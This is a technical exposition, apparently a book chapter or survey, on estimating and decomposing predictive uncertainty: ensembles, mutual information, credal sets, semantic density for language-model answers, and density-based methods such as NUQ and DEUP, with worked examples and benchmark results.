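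To turn the similarity scores $s_j$ in a ranked list into probabilities, one usually chooses a temperature $T$ and makes each probability proportional to $e^{s_j/T}$. If two candidates have similarities of 0.606 and 0.600, the odds between them are 7.4 to 1 at $T=0.003$ but only 1.2 to 1 at $T=0.03$. Any spread computed from those probabilities therefore depends on $T$ as well as on the predictor.

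### Splitting the variance

Ensembles allow a split because each member can predict a whole distribution. Suppose member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$. The law of total variance gives

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m[\sigma_m^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m(\mu_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose the three members of an ensemble predict means of 2, 4 and 6, each with a noise variance of 1. The aleatoric part of the variance is 1. The means average 4, so the epistemic part is $(4+0+4)/3=2.67$, and the total is 3.67. Some software divides by $M-1$ instead of the number of members $M$, which makes the epistemic part 4 here. With small ensembles it's worth checking which version a library uses.

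The accuracy of the labels under the braces depends on how good the members are. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, point out that a network trained to predict its own noise variance can't distinguish noise from its own systematic error. In the earlier case, the true output has mean 10 and standard deviation 2. If every member predicts 13, the variance they learn is $4+9=13$, all of it labelled aleatoric, and the epistemic part is zero.

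They demonstrate this with an ensemble fitted to a synthetic curve. The curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth with a lot of noise on the right. The networks failed to fit the oscillations, so epistemic uncertainty should have been high there, but the ensemble gave a low epistemic estimate and an inflated aleatoric one.

When ensemble members share a training set and differ only in their starting weights and data order, their spread also omits the variation that would come from training on a different sample of data. Fitting each member to a different resample would add some of that variation, but would not reveal errors that all members share, such as a wrong extrapolation.

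### Splitting the entropy

For classifiers the usual measure is entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$. If member $m$ predicts class probabilities $p_m$ and $\bar p$ is their average, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m[H(p_m)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(Y;m\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The last term is the mutual information between the output and the choice of member. It measures how much one would learn on average about the output from finding out which member is right.

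| Members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 nats | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 nats | 0.69 | 0 |

Only the split shows that the first pair disagree. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) gives both the variance and entropy versions of this split. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) shows that both are cases of one identity, in which any concave measure of uncertainty splits into the members' average uncertainty and a non-negative remainder that is zero when the members agree.

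Mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members. With five members the ceiling is 1.61 nats, however many classes there are.

Mutual information also has odd properties. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats objections that Wimmer and colleagues raised in 2023, among them that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance and that it changes when all predictions shift together. Two-class examples show both. If every probability of B between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the mutual information is 0.19 nats, about half the value for two members at 0.9 and 0.1. Shifting two members from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 1.0 raises it from 0.020 to 0.075 nats, although the gap between them stays the same.

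The second property is defensible because, under log loss, ruling out a class entirely is a much stronger claim than moving its probability from 0.6 to 0.4. The first is more of a problem for anyone who wants a high score to mean complete uncertainty.

A practical problem may matter more than either. The same paper cites work by Tomov and colleagues in which estimators of epistemic uncertainty became nearly random once the labels contained real noise. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) cites a benchmark where the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of modern methods often had rank correlations above 0.94. If the two scores rank your inputs almost identically, splitting the total uncertainty into them adds little.

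### When variance misleads

Two models forecast how far a car will be from its current line after a junction. The first gives equal probability to 2 m left and 2 m right. The second gives probability 0.5 to going straight on and 0.25 each to 2.83 m left and 2.83 m right. Both forecasts have mean 0 and variance 4 m², so the epistemic variance, which is the variance of the two means, is zero even though the forecasts have no outcome in common. Their mutual information is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two models.

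Guilhoto and colleagues address this failure in active learning, where the score determines which data to label next. Mutual information would detect the failure, but it has no closed form when each member predicts a mixture of Gaussians. They therefore compute a lower bound on it by taking a lower bound on the entropy of the pooled prediction and subtracting an upper bound on the average entropy of the members.

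For the three members with means of 2, 4 and 6, this lower bound is 0.54 nats. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes an upper bound based on the total variance, which here is $\tfrac12\ln(3.67/1)=0.65$ nats. The mutual information therefore lies between 0.54 and 0.65 nats, and in this well-behaved case it largely agrees with the variance. The two measures diverge when predictions have several modes, heavy tails or very unequal noise.

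On three benchmarks with several modes, the lower bound matched or beat random selection, variance and two established selection methods. It is better for ranking inputs than for estimating the amount of uncertainty. If all members predict the same bell curve, the true value is zero, but the bound is −0.15 nats per output dimension.

Variance also needs a meaningful distance between outputs, which class labels lack. If cat is 1, dog is 2 and bus is 3, a disagreement between cat and bus counts four times as much as one between cat and dog, and renumbering the classes changes the score. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) avoids this by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Its measure of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, summed over classes. For two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1,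 0.9), the sum is $0.16+0.16=0.32$.

This version also identifies the classes that the members disagree about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) connects it to mutual information by expanding the entropy to second order, which gives roughly

$$I\approx\frac12\sum_k\frac{\mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k})}{\bar p_k}.$$

The pair at 0.8 and 1.0 scored much higher than the pair at 0.4 and 0.6 because dividing by $\bar p_k$ gives more weight to disagreement about an unlikely class.

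### Set size and credal sets

The simplest replacement for variance is the number of distinct outputs in the set, or the logarithm of that number. Counting requires neither distances nor probabilities, but it gives an unlikely output the same weight as a likely one.

A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions that all count as plausible, with none treated as more believable than another. We can build one from an ensemble by taking the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class and including every distribution within those limits. If an ensemble's two members give class B probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the interval for class B has a width of 0.8.

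A third member at 0.5 leaves the interval unchanged, but the mutual information falls from 0.37 to 0.25 nats. If 99 members predict 0.1 and one predicts 0.9, the width is still 0.8 and the mutual information is only 0.017. A single badly trained member can determine the size of a credal set. Extra members can widen the intervals but never narrow them, so one shouldn't compare widths between ensembles of different sizes.

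Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether the choice of representation matters in practice. Earlier comparisons had usually changed the predictor along with the representation, so they treated the same members' predictions both as equally weighted samples from a distribution and as a credal set. They compared the two on six kinds of predictor, including deep ensembles of five networks and dropout with ten passes, and trained each kind ten times.

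For the distribution they used mutual information, label-wise variance and a Wasserstein measure, which is the smallest total distance from the members to one central distribution. They measured the credal sets in three ways:

- The generalised Hartley measure extends the logarithm of set size to credal sets.
- Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes.
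- The entropy difference subtracts the lowest entropy in the set from the highest.

The table gives averages over predictors and runs. The accuracy–rejection area is roughly the average accuracy as the predictor abstains on more and more inputs. The other columns are AUROCs for OOD detection.

| Measure | Accuracy–rejection area, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against clothing | Ships against corrupted ship images |
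|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.825 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.982 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.830 |
| Wasserstein | 0.982 | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.982 | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.856 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.982 | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Entropy difference | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.793 |

The choice of measure mattered more than the choice of representation. On the ship images, the representations differed by 0.005 when each used its best measure, while the best and worst credal measures differed by 0.063. Across the benchmarks, the Wasserstein measure did best in selective prediction and generalised Hartley did best in OOD detection. The Wasserstein measure beat mutual information, the usual default, everywhere.

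The measures performed almost the same on selective prediction. Accuracy was already high before any abstention, and every measure ranked the same predictor's answers. A team that tests only on this task could easily conclude that all measures of spread are equivalent.

The entropy difference is flawed because, with two classes, it gives an interval from 0.5 to 1 the same maximum score as an interval from 0 to 1. Generalised Hartley sums over all subsets of the classes, and there are 1,024 subsets for ten classes and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. The Wasserstein measure or maximum mean imprecision is more practical for larger problems. The study covers only credal sets built from class-wise intervals, and the measures may behave differently on sets built in other ways.

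### Gating by variance

Another option is to lower the predictor's confidence wherever the members disagree. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, multiply each class probability by

$$\Gamma_k(y)=1-\exp\left(-\frac{\mu(y)}{k\,\sigma(y)}\right)$$

and rescale the results to sum to 1. Here $\mu(y)$ and $\sigma(y)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the members' probabilities for class $y$, and $k$ sets how strongly disagreement counts. The rescaling has an unfortunate side effect. For the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), both classes get the same gate, which cancels out, so the method changes nothing in a case of flat contradiction.

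Their margin score doesn't have this problem. It compares only the two leading classes $i$ and $j$:

$$\mathrm{GMU}=1-\mu(i)\left[1-\exp\left(-\frac{\mu(i)-\mu(j)}{\sigma(i)+\sigma(j)}\right)\right].$$

If the mean probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.31 when both standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.56 when they are 0.2. A tie always scores 1, whether the members disagree or all predict 50%. The margin score therefore measures total uncertainty and doesn't show whether more data would help.

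Gillis and colleagues also found that when they trained ensembles of 100 output layers on a shared network for a long time, the predictions sometimes converged until their variance was close to zero. Every measure of disagreement then falls, whatever the input. It makes sense to track the average variance between members during training, and to suspect this collapse if changing $k$ no longer affects the gated scores.

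### Kernels over sampled answers

Free text has no fixed classes, and two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a common baseline, samples several answers and groups those that imply each other, using a language-inference model that labels pairs of texts as entailing, neutral or contradictory. It then computes the entropy over the groups. Because grouping is all or nothing, "apple" counts as equally far from "granny smith" and "house", whereas kernels allow degrees of similarity.

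Semantic density, which Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, introduced, scores one particular answer $y_*$ by how close it lies to other answers that the model might have given:

$$\mathrm{SD}(y_*\mid x)=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,K(y_*,y_i)}{\sum_i p_i},\qquad K=1-P(\text{contradiction})-\tfrac12P(\text{neutral}).$$

The $y_i$ are distinct sampled answers, and $p_i$ is the model's probability for $y_i$, adjusted for length. The kernel is 1 for two equivalent answers, ½ for unrelated ones and 0 for contradictory ones.

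Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" with weight 0.5, "It is Canberra" with weight 0.3 and "Sydney" with weight 0.2. "Canberra" gets a semantic density of 0.8 and "Sydney" gets 0.2.

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested seven open models on four question-answering datasets, with ten sampled answers per question. Semantic density had the highest AUROC for separating right from wrong answers in 26 of the 28 model-dataset combinations, and four samples were usually enough. But the test design favored semantic density over semantic entropy, because they scored every distinct answer to a question separately, and semantic entropy gives all answers to the same question the same score. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.69 in their tests. Nikitin and colleagues judged one answer per question and got 0.77 and 0.79 for semantic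 entropy with two large models. The two studies used different models, but much of the gap probably comes from the test design.

Kernel Language Entropy gives one score per question instead. Nikitin and colleagues put the similarities between all the sampled answers into a matrix, scale it so that the diagonal sums to 1, and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues, known as the von Neumann entropy. For two answers with similarity $s$, the matrix and its eigenvalues are

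$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\s&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1\pm s}{2}.$$

The entropy is 0.69 nats for unrelated answers ($s=0$), 0 for identical ones ($s=1$), and 0.33 at $s=0.8$. Semantic entropy is the special case in which every similarity is either 0 or 1, so at $s=0.8$ it would have to be either 0.69 or 0.

The method builds a graph of the answers from the inference model's labels and lets similarity diffuse along its edges for a time $t$, which acts as a bandwidth. If $t$ is too large, all answers look alike and the entropy goes to zero.

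The method did better in most of its comparisons across 12 models and five datasets. With Llama 2 70B Chat, its AUROC was 0.87 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy, and 0.84 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.77. With Falcon 40B on questions from Google searches, it was slightly worse, at 0.76 compared with 0.78. The best version doesn't need the model's token probabilities, so it also works with models that return only text.

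*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single tokens. Its score is high only if the likely tokens contradict each other, as "699" and "499" do when completing a price that begins "$1,". A split between "an" and "the" scores low because it affects only the wording. Over the fifth of recalled errors ranked most suspicious, the score's precision averaged 78%, against 69% for the strongest competitor, which was slightly better overall but at least eight times slower.

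These kernels are all placed on outputs, whereas the kernel density estimates for familiarity place them on training inputs. The two are easy to confuse because both are called "density". A semantic density of 1 means that the model keeps giving the same answer, which it can do even when the answer is false or the question is unlike anything in its training data.

Repeated sampling also predicts errors less well when the task involves reasoning. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.804 on TriviaQA but 0.663 on MMLU, a set of exam questions that demand more reasoning. They also trained a small network to predict the distribution of answers from the model's internal state, before the model writes anything. The network's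 AUROCs were 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.623 on MMLU, close to the 0.699 and 0.647 of the sampled dispersion it had learned to imitate, without drawing 32 samples per question.

Walha and colleagues add a second level of sampling to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For a question such as who has won the most World Series in baseball, they generate several clarifications (the team with the most titles, or the player) and sample answers to each. They then split the von Neumann entropy as one would for an ensemble, but with the labels reversed. Disagreement between clarifications counts as aleatoric, because it comes from the ambiguity of the question, and the remaining spread within each clarification counts as epistemic.

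### Ranking molecules from mass spectra

*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) compares most of these scores on the task of deciding when to trust a program that identifies a molecule from its tandem mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into. The program uses a network to predict a fingerprint of 4,096 probabilities, each for the presence of one substructure. It then ranks up to 256 known molecules that have the right chemical formula by how similar their fingerprints are to the predicted one.

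The test set had 17,556 spectra from 2,998 molecules, none of them in the training data. An ensemble of five networks ranked the correct molecule first for 13% of spectra, in the top 5 for 27% and in the top 20 for 48%. Knowing when to abstain is valuable at such error rates.

Jürgens and colleagues measured uncertainty in the ranking, the fingerprint and the input. For the ranking, they converted each member's similarities into probabilities over the list and split the entropy as above. They also tried rank variance, which is how much the top candidates' positions vary between members. For the fingerprint, they split the entropy of each bit and summed the results. For the input, they used distances to the training data in the network's feature space. The table shows the area under the risk–coverage curve, rescaled so that 0 means abstaining in a perfect order and 1 means abstaining in a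 random order.

| Score | Measured on | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | Ranking | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.359 |
| Aleatoric part | Ranking | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.407 |
| Mutual information | Ranking | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.485 |
| Rank variance | Ranking | 0.473 | 0.373 | 0.324 |
| Probability of the leading candidate | Ranking | 0.366 | 0.406 | 0.498 |
| Gap between the two highest similarities | Ranking | 0.439 | 0.576 | 0.696 |
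| Total entropy | Fingerprint | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.911 |
| Mutual information | Fingerprint | 0.939 | 0.957 | 0.971 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Input | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.929 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Input | 0.977 | 0.928 | 0.893 |
| Number of candidates | List | 0.548 | 0.453 | 0.390 |

Fingerprint uncertainty was close to useless because success depends on the other molecules on the candidate list, which only a score computed on the list takes into account. A network can predict nearly every substructure with high confidence and still fail if several candidates share them, while an uncertain fingerprint is enough if the correct molecule looks unlike all the others.

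When Jürgens and colleagues changed the target to the similarity between the predicted and true fingerprints, the order reversed. Fingerprint entropy scored 0.367 and the aleatoric part of the ranking entropy scored 0.755. But most of that advantage disappeared when they rounded the predicted probabilities to 0 or 1 before measuring similarity (0.818 against 0.809). Entropy and the unrounded similarity both depend on how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1, so the choice of target produced part of the apparent advantage.

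Input distance did badly even after tuning, scoring 0.886 at best. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the network learns features for predicting fingerprints, and that nothing in this training would place hard retrieval problems far from the training data. The test design may also have contributed, since every test molecule was new and distances may have varied less than in a deployment that mixes familiar and unfamiliar compounds.

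Mutual information was worse than total entropy at all three cut-offs. This is expected if the aim is to avoid mistakes, since errors come from ambiguous spectra as well as from gaps in what the network has learned. The probability of the leading candidate needs only one network and came close to the best score for the top 1. With a stronger transformer network, it was the best score for the top 1 (0.356, against 0.365 for total entropy), but total entropy remained better for the top 5 and top 20.

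The length of the candidate list was a surprisingly good uncertainty score by itself, because longer lists are harder. It stopped working when Jürgens and colleagues selected candidates by mass instead of formula, which filled nearly every list to the limit of 256. List length then scored between 0.97 and 1.02, where lower is better, while total entropy still scored between 0.46 and 0.53. A logistic regression on many scores improved the top-20 result from 0.322 to 0.277 but made the top-1 result slightly worse.

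The lists always contain the true molecule, but real lists may not. If the true molecule is missing and another candidate happens to resemble the predicted fingerprint, every member may rank that candidate first, and the ranking will look certain.

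## Combining density and spread into two scores

The sum of the kernel weights around an input estimates how dense the training data are there, and the labels of the weighted points show how much the outcome varies. A standard formula for the error of a local average combines the two. In 2022 Kotelevskii and colleagues used it to build Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification (NUQ), which gives each input an aleatoric and an epistemic score.

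### The variance of a local average

Suppose labels are 0 or 1, and let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability of a 1 at input $x$. The Nadaraya-Watson estimate of that probability is a kernel-weighted average of the training labels $y_i$:

$$\hat\eta(x)=\frac{\sum_i K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)y_i}{\sum_i K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)}.$$

How far would this average move if we kept the training inputs and drew their labels again? Let $w_i$ be training point $i$'s share of the total weight. If $\eta$ hardly changes across the kernel, every label that matters has a variance of about $\sigma^2(x)=\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))$, and the average has a variance of about $\sigma^2(x)\sum_i w_i^2$. With $n$ equally weighted neighbours, $\sum_i w_i^2$ is $1/n$, as for the average of $n$ coin flips. For kernel weights, we need two approximations that hold when many points lie within reach:

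$$\sum_i K\approx Nh^d\,p(x),\qquad \sum_i K^2\approx Nh^d\,p(x)\,R(K),\qquad R(K)=\int K(u)^2\,du.$$

Since $\sum_i w_i^2=\sum_i K^2/(\sum_i K)^2$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\tau^2(x)\approx\frac{R(K)\,\sigma^2(x)}{N h^d\,p(x)}.$$

The local average is thus about as precise as a plain average of $Nh^dp(x)/R(K)$ labels. For a Gaussian kernel in one dimension, $R(K)=1/(2\sqrt\pi)\approx0.28$.

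A wider bandwidth makes $\tau$ smaller but doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. If $\eta$ changes within the width of the kernel, the average is biased, and $\tau$ doesn't include this bias. The finite-sample bound of Kotelevskii and colleagues has a separate term for this bias, which grows with $h^2$.

The paper's list of kernel constants puts $h^d$ in the numerator of $\tau^2$, but its consistency proof puts it in the denominator, which agrees with the derivation above. With $h=0.1$ and $d=1$, the version in the list makes $\tau$ ten times too small. This affects any sum that includes $\tau$, though not a ranking by $\tau$ alone.

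### From the variance to the scores

A classifier that predicts 1 whenever $\hat\eta\ge\frac12$ makes the best possible choice unless $\hat\eta$ and $\eta$ fall on opposite sides of ½. If $\eta=0.7$ and $\hat\eta=0.4$, the classifier predicts 0, and its excess risk is $0.7-0.3=0.4$. In general, when the estimate falls on the wrong side of ½, the excess risk is $|2\eta-1|$ and the estimate is off by at least $|\eta-\frac12|$. The excess risk is therefore at most $2|\hat\eta-\eta|$, which is 0.6 in this example.

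The actual error $\hat\eta-\eta$ is unknown. But with enough data and a small enough bandwidth it is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, and the average absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\tau$. This gives the NUQ scores:

$$U_a=\min(\eta,1-\eta),\qquad U_e=2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\tau\approx1.6\,\tau,\qquad U_t=U_a+U_e.$$

$U_a$ is the lowest achievable error, and $U_e$ approximates an upper bound on the average excess risk. Both are in units of error probability, so adding them makes sense. In practice, one must substitute the estimates $\hat\eta$ and $\hat p$ for the true values. With more than two classes, $U_a$ is one minus the largest class probability, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest value of $p_c(1-p_c)$ over the classes.

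### Three inputs

The table shows the scores for three inputs, using 1,000 one-dimensional training points and a Gaussian kernel with $h=0.1$. The first input is in a crowded region where the classes tie, the second is in a sparse region, and the third is almost isolated.

| | Crowded | Sparse | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $\eta$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Density $p$ | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
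| $Nhp$ | 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Label variance $\sigma^2$ | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Aleatoric score $U_a$ | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Epistemic score $U_e$ | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Total $U_t$ | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0 |

The isolated input has the lowest density of the three, but its epistemic score is exactly zero. The variance formula divides the label variance by the density, and the label variance at this input is zero.

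A score of zero is correct if $\eta$ really is 1 throughout the neighbourhood, because every label there would be a 1 and even a classifier that had seen only one of them would be right. But NUQ has to use the estimate $\hat\eta$, which in such an empty region usually depends on one distant training point. A single label has no variance, so the score is zero whether or not that label is a good guide to the new input.

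The sparse input often has the same problem. On average, three training points lie within three bandwidths of it. If there are exactly three, they all have the same label with probability $0.9^3+0.1^3=0.73$. When they do, the estimated label variance is essentially zero, so the epistemic score is also essentially zero instead of the 0.36 in the table.

One remedy is to assume the largest possible label variance, 0.25, everywhere, so that the epistemic score depends only on density. The scores become 0.06, 0.60 and 1.89, and the last should be capped at 1 because excess risk can't be higher. A milder remedy is to add half an imaginary label of each class before estimating $\eta$. The isolated input has the equivalent of 0.18 real labels, so its estimate falls from 1 to 0.58 and its label variance rises to 0.24. The crowded input has the equivalent of 177 real labels, so the imaginary ones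 hardly change its estimate.

The other two scores are too high if we read them as excess risk. For the crowded input, the true excess risk is zero, because either answer is wrong half the time. For the sparse input, it is at most about 0.08 on average, because there is a 10% chance of choosing the wrong class, and doing so adds 0.8 to the risk. The epistemic score is better at ranking inputs than at measuring how much error a better predictor would avoid.

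### What the NUQ experiments tested

NUQ treats the features of a trained network as its inputs, so its scores describe a kernel classifier on those features, not the network itself. The classifier and the network predicted the same class for 97.5% of CIFAR-100 test images. Where they disagreed, the aleatoric score was on average at its 95th percentile, so using the classifier's scores for the network seems safe on in-distribution images.

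In the one experiment where the true $\eta$ was known, Kotelevskii and colleagues drew 5,000 points from three overlapping bell curves and compared the epistemic score with the gap $|\hat\eta-\eta|$. In their plots, the score followed the gap well. The image experiments tested whether the score could detect OOD inputs. The table shows AUROCs for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs.

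| Score | House numbers | LSUN scenes | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.778 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy of average prediction | 0.829 | 0.865 | 0.837 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, density only | 0.896 | 0.921 | 0.971 |
| NUQ, epistemic score | 0.897 | 0.923 | 0.968 |

NUQ used one Gaussian per class for its density here, as Deep Deterministic Uncertainty does. The last two rows therefore differ mainly in the label variance, which made almost no difference, possibly because density varies by many more orders of magnitude than label variance in a space with 2,048 features.

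The ImageNet results were more impressive. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, NUQ had an AUROC of 0.995. The next best score, the entropy of predictions averaged over altered copies of the image, had 0.858, and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty had 0.801. The gap was smaller on ImageNet-O, where NUQ had 0.824 and SNGP, which puts an approximate Gaussian process on the network's last layer, had 0.758. (The paper's discussion swaps the names of the two datasets; these figures follow its results table.) But NUQ used a kernel density estimate on ImageNet, and the comparison doesn't include a score based on kernel density alone, without the label variance. The gain may therefore come entirely from the better density estimate.

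NUQ also had an advantage when training data was scarce. With 200 training points from two interlocking half-moons, its total score was high in the unreliable region between the classes, while Deep Deterministic Uncertainty did not give high uncertainty there. With 2,000 points the two methods looked similar. Text experiments with the language model ELECTRA showed the same trend. In OOD detection with very small training sets, SNGP was slightly better than NUQ on one dataset and much worse on another. On a sentiment task, most of the methods were about equal once they had 1.5% of the training data.

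These comparisons date from 2022, and none of them shows that the sum $U_t$ detects OOD inputs better than a density score alone.

### Learning the combination from errors

NUQ gets its formula from theory. Another approach is to let a second model learn from actual errors how density and spread should combine. Lahlou and colleagues call theirs Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP). With a fixed training set it works as follows:

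1. Train the main predictor and keep some labelled examples aside.
2. Compute the predictor's loss on each held-out example.
3. Fit an error predictor $e(x)$ to those losses, using squared error.
4. Subtract an estimate $a(x)$ of the aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic score is $u(x)=e(x)-a(x)$.

The held-out losses include the shared mistakes that spread misses.

The hard part is estimating the noise $a(x)$ to subtract. If the outcome is noiseless, as in many computer simulations, $a(x)$ is zero. If a laboratory can repeat a measurement, the variance between repeats estimates $a(x)$. When neither applies, Lahlou and colleagues suggest setting $a(x)$ to zero. The score then estimates total error, which is only an upper bound on the epistemic part. It can still rank inputs by epistemic uncertainty if the noise is about the same everywhere. Because $e$ and $a$ are both estimates, their difference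 can be negative and may need a floor at zero.

The error predictor takes density and spread as inputs, usually as logarithms. They matter most when the main predictor keeps changing, as in active learning. A region where an earlier model made large errors may now be well covered by training data, so an error predictor whose only input is $x$ learns from out-of-date targets. The density of the current training data and the variance of the current model provide information about what has changed. Each newly labelled point also provides a fresh error, if one records the loss before adding the point to the training set.

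In their image test, Lahlou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the OOD inputs. The error predictor received a density from a normalising flow (a neural density model) and a variance from a Gaussian process on network features. To give the error predictor examples of unfamiliar inputs, they trained classifiers on some of the CIFAR-10 classes and recorded their errors on the rest. They scored each house number by its actual loss, counting any confident answer as an error.

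| Score | Rank correlation with OOD error | AUROC for OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |
| Ensemble | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| Variance from the Gaussian process | 0.378 | 0.929 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |

DEUP ordered OOD inputs by error better than the ensemble did, although its correlation of 0.426 still leaves much of the ordering unexplained. It was no better than the ensemble at telling OOD inputs from familiar ones. Unlike the other methods, DEUP had been trained on unfamiliar classes, though not on images of house numbers. Training it took about as much compute as training an ensemble of five networks. Lahlou and colleagues did not subtract any aleatoric uncertainty here, so the test measured how well DEUP predicted error, not how well it estimated epistemic uncertainty.

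The other experiments mostly used the score to choose which input to try next.

- **Optimisation.** The task was to find the maximum of an unknown function. DEUP reached it on a one-dimensional function with many local peaks, where a Gaussian process often got stuck and needed more than 50 steps on average. On a ten-dimensional test function, DEUP found the maximum in all three runs and the Gaussian process did not.
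- **Exploration.** On CartPole, where a learner has to balance a pole on a cart, the score served as a bonus for trying unfamiliar states, with the log of a kernel density estimate as an extra input. Over five runs, the learner improved faster than with occasional random actions, dropout or a bootstrapped ensemble.
- **Drug combinations.** The predicted errors correlated better with the actual errors on test combinations than the spread of an ensemble or of dropout passes did. Both of those consistently underestimated the errors.

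Different inputs helped the error predictor on different tasks. On the one-dimensional function, $x$ alone was not enough, and density added nothing once the variance was included. On the ten-dimensional function, including $x$ made the results worse because the error predictor overfitted to it.

### A second model on neighbourhood statistics

Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, trained a second model to predict whether a network is wrong, using inputs similar to NUQ's. For each image, the second model receives the ten nearest training points in feature space, whether each one's label matches the network's prediction, and the network's confidence. It can learn from the mistakes the network makes on its own training set, if there are any.

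They tested it on an ImageNet classifier. The first two columns below are AUROCs for detecting mistakes, and the last two are for detecting OOD images.

| Score | Mistakes, validation images | Mistakes, corrupted images | Unknown classes | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.818 | 0.938 |
| Distance to neighbours | 0.772 | 0.826 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Neighbours' label agreement | 0.818 | 0.844 | 0.822 | 0.927 |
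| Mahalanobis distance | 0.786 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.906 |
| Second model | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.948 |

Distance predicted mistakes poorly on ordinary validation images, probably because most of those mistakes are confusions between similar classes in well-covered regions. The second model beat the best individual score in all four columns, but only by 0.010 to 0.018. The OOD tests also left out all familiar images that the network had misclassified. This makes confidence look like a better OOD detector than it would be in use, where difficult familiar images would also be flagged.

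### Tying the variance to the density

In Bayesian linear regression, density and spread don't need combining, because the spread of the plausible lines at an input already depends on where the training inputs lie. Suppose the prior on the weights has variance $1/\alpha$ and the noise has variance $1/\beta$. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, the predictive variance at $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac1\beta}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{x^\top\left(\beta X^\top X+\alpha I\right)^{-1}x}_{\text{uncertainty about the line}}.$$

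Park and Blei (2024) point out in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* that the second term is proportional to an energy $E(x)=\frac12x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$, where $\Sigma=\frac1N(X^\top X+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}I)$. This energy is the negative log density, without its additive constant, of a zero-mean Gaussian fitted to the training inputs.

Suppose we predict the length of a bean from its weight with a line through the origin, using five beans that weigh 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 g. With a noise variance of 1 and a very weak prior, the second term is $x^2/167$, because the squared weights sum to 167. It is 0.15 at 5 g and 1.35 at 15 g. This term doesn't depend on the labels, and the noise variance is the same everywhere, so a few neighbours whose labels happen to agree can't cancel the low density the way they do in NUQ.

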